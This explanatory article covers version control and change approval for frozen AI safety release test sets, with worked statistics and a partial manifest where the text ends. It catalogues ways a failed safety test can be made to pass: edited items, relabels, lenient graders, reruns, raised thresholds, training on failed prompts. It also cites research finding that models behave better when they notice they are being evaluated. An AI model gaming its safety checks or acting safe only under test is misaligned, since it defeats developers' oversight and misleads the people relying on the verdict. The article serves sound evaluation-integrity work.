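# Version control and change approval for frozen AI safety release sets

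## What a frozen release set is and which parts of it can change

A release set is the collection of test material that an AI developer uses to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. It consists of test items (usually prompts), a label for each item that records the correct judgement, rules for grading the answers, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. Freezing the set fixes one version of it, so that any later change creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. Developers do this so that nobody can alter a test after seeing the result it produced. Sets still need to change, because prompts become outdated and labels turn out to be wrong. Version control keeps a record of these changes, and change approval is the permission required to make them.

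### From prompts to a verdict

The test runs on a candidate model, which is a specific model version with the settings and safeguards the developer proposes to release it with. The candidate answers each item, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the answer meets the label. Someone then counts the results and applies a pass rule to reach a verdict.

The label and the grader are separate. The label belongs to the item and exists before any model has answered. For a prompt that asks for help with a burglary, it might read "any usable instructions count as unsafe". The grader then decides whether an answer contains usable instructions. It can misread an answer even when the label is correct, or repeatedly apply a wrong label faithfully. A grader can also be tested against labels itself. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes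 a model that classifies text against written policies, and OpenAI counted it accurate on an input only if its output exactly matched the "golden set labels" for every policy.

The example used from here on is invented. A release set holds 1,000 prompts, mostly harmful requests with some harmless look-alikes. The candidate answers each prompt once and passes if at most 10 answers (1.0%) are unsafe.

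*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on requests that break the rules, or roughly 2 failures per 1,000. By comparison, 1.0% looks lenient, but the failure rate depends heavily on how hard the prompts are. A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

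Under the invented rule, a model that refused all 1,000 prompts would pass with a perfect score. Because of this kind of flaw, laboratories also measure needless refusals. According to the LessWrong commentary, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. In the example, a separate check covers needless refusals.

### Absolute limits and paired comparisons

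The 1.0% rule is an absolute limit because it compares the candidate's score only with a fixed number. The alternative is a paired comparison, in which the candidate and the previous model answer the same items under the same conditions and the rule applies only to the difference between their scores. Items that both models answer safely, or both answer unsafely, don't affect the difference. If, out of *n* prompts, only the candidate answers *b* unsafely and only the previous model answers *c* unsafely, the unsafe rate changes by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. With *b* = 7, *c* = 2 and *n* = 1,000, the candidate's unsafe rate is 0.5 percentage points higher. A paired rule might require that *b* not exceed *c*, or it might allow a small margin for noise.

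The two rules can disagree. Suppose that both models also fail on the same 2 further prompts. The candidate then has 9 unsafe answers and its predecessor 4, so the candidate passes the absolute limit but fails the comparison. A candidate with 11 unsafe answers whose predecessor had 14 fails the absolute limit but passes the comparison. Comparisons also allow gradual decline. If each release may be 0.2 points worse than the last, results can worsen by a full point over five releases while every release passes. An absolute limit prevents that, but a limit of 1.0% is meaningful only for the particular prompts used to measure it.

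Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, shows traces of both. It gives automated safety scores only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, such as +0.10% on text and −0.33% on questions about images, and does not state whether Google DeepMind paired these results item by item. For child safety, it reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds", which sounds like an absolute limit, but gives no numbers.

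### What sits outside the release set

A development set contains the test items that developers may look at and tune against while they build the model. Google's first technical report on the Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), separates "development evaluations", which are used to improve the model during training, from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs for governance and review. The assurance datasets are "strictly held out", and only high-level insights from them go back into training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) keeps this separation and explains that it is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model gets good at the test's particular prompts without getting safer in general.

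A team can know what its model has to achieve without seeing the held-out prompts. Google's guidance for outside developers, for example, describes development evaluations as a running check against the model's "launch criteria". The difference between development and held-out evaluations also matters when reading model cards. The automated scores in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card come from evaluations that Google DeepMind ran during development, not from the held-out ones.

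Red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. Open-ended red-teaming has no fixed set of test items, so the failures it finds are important but can't be turned into a failure rate. A team that finds three failures in a week might have been outdone by another team that would have found thirty. These findings can become test items later. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, on an image generator, describes red-teaming as a source of areas for both development and assurance evaluations to cover. The Astra card includes both fixed and open-ended red-teaming. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts, written by attacker models, and reports the share that Astra refused. It also ran attackers that adapt to each reply over several turns, so the conversations can differ each time. Only the fixed prompts could go into a frozen set unchanged. For the adaptive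 attackers, a developer would have to freeze the attacking program and the number of attempts it is allowed.

The safety frameworks that laboratories publish set out which risks concern the company and who makes decisions about them, but they seldom list test items. Two release sets with quite different prompts could therefore serve the same framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in words. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. OpenAI's staff then develop or adopt evaluations that indicate when a model may have reached a level, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.

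### Five parts that can change

One harmful request in the invented set is "My neighbour is away this week. How do I open her front door without a key?" Its harmless look-alike is "I have lost my key. How do I open my own front door without it?" The candidate answers both with the same instructions for picking a lock, which is unsafe in the first case and fine in the second.

Suppose 11 of the candidate's answers are counted as unsafe, one more than the limit. The eleventh might be the answer about the neighbour's door, which is a real failure, or the one about the user's own door, which was wrongly counted as unsafe. In either case, changing any of five parts of the test can turn the fail into a pass even though the model hasn't changed.

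| Part | If the eleventh answer is a real failure (neighbour's door) | If the eleventh answer is a false alarm (own door) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Swap the prompt for an easier one | Swap the prompt for one that makes ownership clearer |
| Labels | Relabel lock-picking instructions as acceptable general knowledge | Correct a label that treats all lock-picking instructions as unsafe |
| Grader | Switch to a grader that clears any answer with a warning attached | Replace a grader that flags every mention of picking a lock |
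| Running conditions | Run the prompt again until the model happens to refuse | Repair a script that sent the answer to the grader under the wrong prompt |
| Threshold | Raise the limit to 1.1% | Raise the limit to 1.1% |

The changes in the middle column hide a dangerous answer, while most of those in the right column are repairs that a careful team should make. A reader cannot tell the two kinds apart from the final count. Raising the threshold is different because it passes the candidate without anyone having looked at the eleventh answer.

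Changes to the items can work through the denominator too. Add 100 easy prompts that the candidate answers safely, and 11 unsafe answers out of 1,100 come to exactly 1.0%, a pass. Delete the neighbour prompt without replacing it, and 10 out of 999 come to 1.001%, which is a fail if the rule is a strict percentage and a pass if someone rounds to one decimal place. The rounding therefore belongs in the written rule. A mild real case comes from Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores on an internal test of engineering problem-solving, with slightly more problems than an earlier report had used. Anthropic calls the two sets of figures "not directly comparable", while expecting the effect to be small. (This was a capability test, and nothing indicates that a release hung on it.)

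The grader in the middle column is realistic. In 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported on Anthropic research into the weaknesses of model graders. One weakness it described is that a grader may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful information follows. False alarms are also common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that staff checked flagged answers by hand and judged the apparent losses in safety to be "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. That may well be right, but a review that starts from flagged answers can only lower the unsafe count, because it does not reach the harmful answers that the grader missed.

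Running conditions cover everything about how a test is given, including the accompanying instructions, the available tools, the number of attempts, and how long the model may reason. They can change a score substantially. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks that offered chances to do damage, such as making an unauthorized payment. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, and in 8.0% with it. Under a hypothetical limit of 10%, the model would pass only with the policy. For GPT-6 Astra the gap was small, 3.4% against 3.0%. Users get the policy by default, so a test of the product should include it, but a test of the bare model should not. This is why the definition of a candidate includes settings and safeguards. Anyone who adds a safeguard after a failed run has submitted a new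 candidate, and the record should show that. In the same card, OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on.

Results sometimes land close to a threshold, so a small change to the threshold can change how they are classified. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as a sign of notable capability, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872. A high score here is a reason for concern, and the threshold prompts closer attention without deciding the release, but raising it to 0.81 would still have put the first score below it. Anthropic adds that it did not modify these tests except to keep tools and infrastructure compatible. Readers need a statement like that before giving any weight to a margin of 0.002.

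An exception is an approval to release one model despite a failed or missing check. It changes none of the five parts. In the example, the model still fails, with 11 unsafe answers against a limit of 10, but someone with the authority to do so releases it anyway. The next candidate faces the same limit. Raising the limit to let this model through would also have let through every later model with 11 unsafe answers.

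### How little laboratories disclose

Laboratories say that their tests change. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time", so scores from older cards are generally not comparable. Google DeepMind gives the same warning in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, where it writes that it has refined its automated evaluations and updated its query sets. Laboratories also occasionally report that a test stayed the same. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that the company reused its "standard refusal evaluation" from the Grok 4 card. These notices do not list the items added or removed, name whoever approved the change, or give the results that person had already seen.

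The documents around the tests have better change records than the tests themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four dated versions of the company's safety framework, from 1.0 in May 2024 to 3.1 in April 2026. In the Astra card's public change log, OpenAI recorded on 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the card, that it had corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. The entry is useful because it gives the date, the affected scores and the general cause, but the log tracks changes to a published document, not to an internal release set.

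Reporting on public benchmarks is thin as well. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce them, such as generation or prompting settings. The audit did not cover internal sets, and it is weak evidence that internal records are equally poor, since a laboratory may keep meticulous records and publish none of them. Outsiders have no way to check. For example, someone reading the Gemini 3.1 Pro card cannot tell whether Google DeepMind updated its query sets before or after seeing the new model's results on the old ones.

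## Why the set is frozen before any candidate is scored

If a developer can change the test after seeing a candidate's score, a pass may reflect the change more than the candidate. Freezing the set before scoring prevents this, but it does not solve the separate problem of a developer submitting one candidate after another until one passes.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. Suppose the prompts in the invented release set, which has a limit of 10 unsafe answers in 1,000, are a random sample of the requests that worry the developer. A model's true unsafe rate is the share of all such requests that it answers unsafely. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 99% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1.5% ought to fail, but it passes about 12% of the time because some samples happen to include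 few of the prompts it answers unsafely. The safer model is about eight times as likely to pass, so a pass is a good reason to think that the candidate resembles the safer model.

If the developer responds to every fail by revising labels, swapping prompts or raising the limit until the candidate passes, safe and unsafe models will both pass every time, and a pass will no longer help anyone tell them apart. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. It would still be informative to know that a candidate had passed the original version, but a bare announcement of a pass leaves out which version was used.

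Changes made after a fail do more harm because people don't look for faults evenly. A team that fails with 11 unsafe answers will reread those 11 carefully, and that review can only lower the count. If it had passed with 9, it might have reread nothing. One-sided review of labels needs its own safeguards. A frozen set can contain just as many faults, but nobody can have chosen which ones to fix after seeing this candidate's result.

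### What happened when trial plans could drift

Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer and have measured it. Before a clinical trial starts, its investigators are supposed to state their outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment. If they choose afterwards, they can pick an outcome that looks good only by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and a useless treatment, the probability that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

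Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, its registry entry. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them as new. The team judged that 58 of the trials (87%) needed a correction and wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters.

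All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that forbids undeclared changes, so an official rule wasn't enough to prevent them. The study doesn't show why the outcomes changed, or how often the changes made the treatment look better. Carelessness probably explains some of them. No one has made the same comparison for AI release tests, so the evidence applies only by analogy. But undeclared changes would be harder to detect in those tests. Goldacre's team could compare the reported outcomes with dated plans that the investigators had filed, and AI laboratories rarely publish anything similar.

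### Several candidates, one test

Even if the developer leaves the test unchanged, submitting more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes. If each candidate independently passes with probability *p*, at least one of *k* candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For five candidates with the same true unsafe rate of 1.5%, *p* is 0.117 and the probability of at least one pass is about 46%.

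| True unsafe rate of every candidate | 1 attempt | 5 independent attempts | 10 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 35% | 88% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 12% | 46% | 71% |
| 2.0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Repeated attempts help most when a model is moderately over the limit. After ten tries, a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 1.2% is almost certain to have passed, while one at 2.0% is still unlikely to have. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence of safety. With five attempts each, a developer whose models have a true rate of 0.5% will almost always get a pass, and a developer whose models have a true rate of 1.5% will get one 46% of the time. The first developer is then about twice as likely to get a pass as the second, down from about eight times as likely with one attempt each. The published score also understates the true rate, since the best of five candidates at 1.5%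 will show between 10 and 11 unsafe answers on average, compared with 15 for an average candidate.

Real candidates are not independent, though. Five versions of one model share most of their training, answer the same 1,000 prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. If they failed on exactly the same prompts, they would all pass or all fail, and five attempts would have the same 12% chance of producing a pass as one. The real chance is between 12% and 46%. Suppose each version averages 15 failures, 10 on prompts that all five versions fail and 5 on prompts that differ from version to version. The chance that at least one version passes is then about 28%.

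Correlation also has a drawback. If the sample happened to miss the prompts that defeat this family of models, it will miss them for every later version too. Five passes on the same set can therefore provide little more evidence of safety than one.

Freezing the set does not correct for repeated attempts. The developer also has to limit the number of attempts beforehand, or at least record how many there were, and report that number with the result.

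### When developers learn from the scores

The discussion so far has assumed that scores don't affect which candidates are built. In practice a team sees a result, changes the model and tries again, which researchers call adaptive reuse of the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is a problem for held-out data, which they call a holdout set. A score on a holdout set is valid because the model is independent of the data in it, and the model loses that independence once earlier results on the set have been used to change it.

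Their simulation shows how large the error can get. An imaginary analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, selects the 500 strongest and combines them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set is over 63%, even though the analyst used that set only to confirm which attributes looked promising and never trained on it in the ordinary sense.

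Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares its value on the training data with its value on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

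Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer within the budget is within τ of the truth, provided that the holdout set has on the order of

(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

examples, where *m* is the number of questions and *B* is the budget. The number of questions enters only through its logarithm, so an analyst can ask a great many as long as few of them reveal a discrepancy. What uses up a holdout set is mainly the informative answers.

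*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for competition leaderboards that publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so participants can't exploit tiny fluctuations. With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the best score so far is, with high probability, at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows much faster with *k*, as √*k*. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log(*k*)/*n*), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

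The guarantee weakens when one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several product teams that query one release set and share what they learn would be similar to one participant with several accounts.

These bounds show how the error grows but are much less useful for setting a limit. The textbook inequality that Blum and Hardt start from bounds the chance that any of *k* preselected models scores more than ε away from its true rate at 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of prompts. For one model and 1,000 prompts, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate, which is far too imprecise for a limit of 1.0%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for rates anywhere between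 0 and 100%. The 12% figure is sharper because it uses the fact that failures are rare.

The theory still offers a practical lesson about how much feedback to give a team. Dwork and colleagues point out that short answers reveal little about the data, and a pass-or-fail verdict is about as short as an answer can be. If a team learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass, it reaches a fifth attempt only after four fails in a row. It could therefore have written down its five candidates in advance, so the arithmetic for five preselected attempts applies.

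A team that receives the list of failed prompts can lower its score much further by training the model to refuse those 15 prompts and little else. The next score may be close to zero while the unsafe rate on new requests is still around 1.5%, and no calculation based on the number of attempts will reveal this gap.

### How much harm reuse has done

Large public tests have held up better than the theory suggests. Blum and Hardt tried their algorithm on submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. They found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard and no statistically significant differences between it and their own. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Participants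 had queried the public data repeatedly, while the final data were used only once.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the models that did best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones, which would be surprising if years of reuse had merely rewarded memorizing quirks of the old test sets. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the new images being slightly harder.

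A paired comparison may still identify the better of two models when a change in difficulty affects both alike, but the same change can move a model across a release set's absolute limit of 1.0%. If a model can score 11 points lower on a supposedly equivalent set of images, then passing by two or three answers is weak evidence about how a model will handle requests outside the set.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, describes a worse case. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. This is the selection effect from the table on a larger scale, and it would occur even if nobody at the company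 learned anything from the votes.

A release set looks closer to the private testing on Chatbot Arena than to a Kaggle contest, unless the laboratory has deliberately made it otherwise. This is a judgement from how such sets work, since nobody has published a measurement. Kaggle's participants don't control the test, but a laboratory often controls both the test and the model. It can look up every failed prompt, choose which variant to put forward and keep the others private. Its verdict can also depend on one or two answers, while the Kaggle results concern overall accuracy on large test sets. In favour of the milder Kaggle case, a laboratory probably submits far fewer candidates than a contest attracts, and it can restrict feedback to a verdict.

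### Apertus and the tests its developers left alone

Apertus is a family of open language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that only three safety benchmarks informed their alignment work: BBQ (social bias), ToxiGen (toxic statements) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge). They did not try to optimize WMDP, because it overlaps with general ability. They held out the other safety benchmarks as a check, although they tracked needless refusals throughout.

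Readers can compare results on the consulted benchmarks with results on the held-out ones for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Role in development | Apertus 1.0 to 1.5, smaller model | Apertus 1.0 to 1.5, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (higher is better) | Consulted | 65.2 to 67.6% | 68.6 to 80.5% |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | Consulted | 70.4 to 81.8% | 62.5 to 86.8% |
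| HarmBench, successful attacks (lower is better) | Held out | 35.2 to 26.5% | 31.9 to 29.1% |
| PolyGloToxicityPrompts, toxic output (lower is better) | Held out | 4.7 to 7.9% | 3.7 to 7.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic output (lower is better) | Held out | 0.2 to 0.5% | 0.2 to 0.5% |

Results improved at both model sizes on the two benchmarks consulted during the work. Of the three held-out benchmarks, results improved on HarmBench and got slightly worse on the two toxicity tests. A reader who saw only ToxiGen would conclude that toxicity had become much less of a problem. Xu and colleagues reasonably describe the toxicity of the model's output as low throughout, but results got worse only on tests that had not guided the work. This doesn't prove overfitting, because the tests measure different things. PolyGloToxicityPrompts covers several languages, and both held-out toxicity tests examine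 text that the model writes itself.

The same pattern appears in their capability tests, where they held out six benchmarks and never used them to choose between model versions. During the later stages of training, the smaller model's average rose by 7.7 points on the development benchmarks and 3.5 on the held-out ones. The larger model's averages rose by 9.0 and 3.2. The two groups contain different tasks, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

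Needless refusals are a warning against expecting too much from watching a number. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the smaller model's refusal rate climbed from 3.6% to 81.5% over those stages, even though the developers were tracking it. (Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so they treat only the trend as meaningful.)

Apertus's developers used benchmark scores and also examined every release candidate by hand, and either the manual examination or its results could block the release. One result shows why it matters when a criterion was set. The candidates reliably warned users about harmful health advice, except in Serbian, the low-resource language in the test. The team did not block the release, reasoning that the candidates improved on other common open models. The team may have agreed on that standard from the start, but the detailed criteria are not public,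 so an outsider can't rule out that the team adopted it after seeing the Serbian answers.

### Objections to a fixed test

A freeze needs to last only for one release decision. A set that a developer froze in March may lack a jailbreak that is common by June. The developer can add new items in the next version, on a schedule that it fixed before seeing the latest scores.

If someone discovers a new attack during a decision, the finding can block the release without entering the frozen set, but outside evidence should not clear a model that fails the set. A single reproducible conversation in which the model gives usable instructions for a weapon shows that the danger exists, whatever the model scored on 1,000 other prompts. Xu and colleagues likewise write that one likely and severe risk can be enough to block a release. A week of fruitless red-teaming yields no failure rate and does not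 cancel a fail. If outside evidence could clear a model, the people who had just seen it fail would go looking for such evidence.

This asymmetry can block safe models, because every additional check is another chance for a false alarm. With five independent checks that each raise a false alarm 2% of the time, about 10% of safe models would fail at least one. A developer should therefore investigate a blocking finding rather than assume it is correct. Freezing the set can also delay a release when the set contains an obvious mistake. A candidate that fails by one answer because of a wrong label has to wait for an approved correction or an exception, even though everyone involved can see the error. The delay is irritating, but it leaves a record that a quiet fix would not.

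Leakage is harder to deal with. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that a person who sits an exam remembers only some of the questions, but testing an AI system through a provider's interface sends the provider the full text of every question. The provider may log the questions, and they may end up in later training data. The paper cites a case in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older programming problems from a competition site and none of 10 recent ones, which suggests memorization. Freezing a set adds to the risk if a developer uses the same version many times, because each run exposes the questions again.

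A frozen set can be private. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions, labels and thresholds private while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Their examples include the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation has finished. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test, who may have an interest in the result. This problem is worst when a laboratory keeps a private test of its own model.

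A developer could also avoid reusing items by freezing the pool of prompts and the sampling procedure, then drawing a new random sample for each attempt. Truong and colleagues discuss economic models in which this kind of randomness discourages gaming. Resampling makes memorizing the test less useful, but it also makes repeated attempts more independent, because each new version gets another chance at an easy sample. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of an undeserved pass in five attempts from 28% towards 46%. A developer who resamples therefore has more reason to limit the number of attempts.

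Tests also saturate, meaning almost all models score close to perfect. Truong and colleagues note that this happened to GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within a year of its launch. A saturated safety set can still reveal that a new model has become worse at something its predecessors handled well, but it can't show which of two passing models is safer, or whether either would withstand harder prompts. That requires harder items, which the developer can add to the next version without affecting the current decision.

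Freezing the set does not prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert misbehaviour by AI models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers increased this awareness, the models misbehaved less, and when they reduced it, the models misbehaved more. A low unsafe rate may therefore partly reflect good behaviour that is specific to tests.

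If a model behaves differently because the prompts are recognizable as a test, a frozen set will reproduce that error in every run. Replacing the prompts after a bad result wouldn't help, since the new ones may be just as recognizable and the developer would lose the fixed comparison. More realistic prompts in the next version may reduce the problem, and so may observations from actual use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Harmful behaviour observed in use can block the next release even if it scores perfectly on the frozen set.

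## How to freeze and version the set

To freeze a release set, a developer fixes everything that could affect the verdict, lists it in one file called a manifest, and makes sure that nobody can change that file unnoticed. The procedure below is recommended and draws on the practices of benchmark maintainers and advice from AI companies. It does not describe any particular laboratory's process.

### The steps in order

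1. Finish reviewing the labels. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, a guide to testing applications, offers a useful standard: two experts in the subject should reach the same verdict.
2. Fix the pass rule, including how to round and what to do about missing answers.
3. Run the whole test on a model that is already public.
4. Write the manifest.
5. Compute the manifest's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.
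6. Remove everyone's permission to edit the files, including that of the people who built the set. Any correction then has to go into a new version.
7. Give the hash to someone outside the team, who records the time. A developer can backdate its own records, and even Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, lets authors choose the date on a change.
8. Score the candidate, using a program that first recomputes the hashes and stops if any of them doesn't match.

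The trial in step 3 is the last chance to repair the test before a release depends on it. Nobody needs the public model to pass, so the team is less tempted to explain away its failures. Some temptation remains because the candidate probably resembles that model and will benefit from any leniency introduced now, so the team should reread a sample of the answers graded safe as well as those graded unsafe. The team sets the pass rule before the trial because knowing that the last model gave 14 unsafe answers could tempt them to set the limit at 15.

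It helps to run the trial twice, to measure how much the results vary when the model stays the same. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a preprint about training a small language model on programs it writes itself, compared successive versions of the model on a fixed exam of 889 questions. Before the main experiment, Schröder ran the original model on the exam twice under identical conditions. The results matched on every question, with 12 correct each time, so any later difference between two versions had to come from the models. Most release tests can't achieve this, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. If the public model's two runs disagree on 6 of the 1,000 prompts in the invented release set, a candidate's passing margin of 2 answers could be due to that randomness.

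The team can also test the grader on answers whose correct verdict the team already knows. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, uses model graders for a small part of the scoring. It accepts a grading prompt only if the prompt is consistently accurate on correct results and on wrong results that are easy to mistake for correct ones. For a safety set, a good example of an unsafe answer that is easy to mistake for a safe one would be usable lock-picking instructions with a stern warning at the top.

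If the trial leads to repairs, the team repeats it before moving on.

### What the manifest has to pin

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a news report on the safety testing recommendations Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, says that Anthropic wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged, can change a score. Anthropic's top priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, to check AI graders against human judgement, and to report statistical uncertainty. Developers should do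 the first two before they freeze the set.

OpenAI similarly advises outside organizations to state the tasks, tools, scoring method, budget and harness (the software that runs the model through the test) in their evaluation reports. For tests of safeguards, it also advises them to state the exact safeguard configuration and how much effort the attackers were allowed.

A manifest for a release decision needs all of this and also the pass rule.

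| Component | What to record | How a change can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The file of prompts, its hash and the number of rows | Harder prompts draw more unsafe answers |
| Labels | The file of labels and its hash | A stricter label makes the same answer unsafe |
| Split | Which items are in the release set and which are in the development set | Developers may have tuned the model on an item that moves across |
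| Grader | The exact model version, its prompt and its settings | A stricter grader flags more of the same answers |
| Scoring code | The hash of the program that reads and counts the verdicts | A bug can count "not unsafe" as "unsafe" |
| System prompt | The full instructions the model receives before each item | An instruction to be careful can reduce unsafe answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) and maximum answer length | A short maximum can cut off an answer before the harmful part |
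| Attempts | The number per prompt and how to combine them | More attempts bring out rarer answers |
| Tools | Each tool and its version | A web search can supply instructions the model doesn't know |
| Time limits | Seconds or steps per item | A model may run out of time before it does any damage |
| Software environment | The hash of a complete copy of the software | An update can make requests fail |
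| Threshold | The largest permitted count, or a percentage with a rounding rule | The score stays the same but the verdict changes |
| Missing or ungraded answers | The number of retries and how to count what is still missing | Leaving them out can remove failures |

Even those that look like technicalities can have effects larger than a limit of 1.0%. In two of Schröder's experiments, the same original model answered 0 and 12 of the same 889 exam questions correctly under different serving configurations, a difference of about 1.3 percentage points.

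The split between training and test data can matter far more. *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that detect malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and code installed to extend an AI agent. One detector scored 0.932 out of 1 when the skills were divided at random between training and testing. When the test skills came from collections the detector had never seen, it scored 0.665 and wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. These detectors learn directly from the training skills, so the gap is probably larger than a release set would show, but both scores come from the same frozen collection.

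Running each prompt more than once requires a rule for combining the results. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of drawing an unsafe answer on any attempt, and the rest have none. With one attempt per prompt, the model fails 5 prompts on average and usually passes overall. With five attempts and a rule that one unsafe answer fails the prompt, each of the 50 has a 41% chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁵), so the same model fails about 20 prompts and almost certainly fails overall. If a prompt fails only when most of its five answers are unsafe, the model fails fewer than one prompt on average.

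Tests with long conversations raise the same issue. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has one AI model play the user and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. The manifest for such a test also has to pin the model that plays the user and its instructions. It has to pin the number of turns too, because each extra turn gives the tested model another chance to fail.

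A product's own system prompt and filters are part of the candidate, and they may not exist yet when the team freezes the set. In that case, the manifest should state that they come with the candidate, and the team should record them before the run.

Missing answers are easy to overlook because nobody has to decide to leave them out. If a run has *u* unsafe answers and *m* missing ones, the true number of unsafe answers is between *u* and *u* + *m*. With a limit of 10 unsafe answers, the candidate certainly passes if *u* + *m* is at most 10 and certainly fails if *u* is more than 10. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. A cautious rule allows two retries after a technical failure, such as a lost connection, and then counts an answer that is still missing as unsafe. Retries must apply only when no answer arrived.

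For the invented set, a short manifest might look like this. The hashes are shortened.

```
release_set:    harmful-requests
version:        7-A   (previous: 6-A)
items:          items.jsonl, 1000 rows, sha256 4be1...90c2
labels:         labels.jsonl, 1000 rows, sha256 a07d...1f3e
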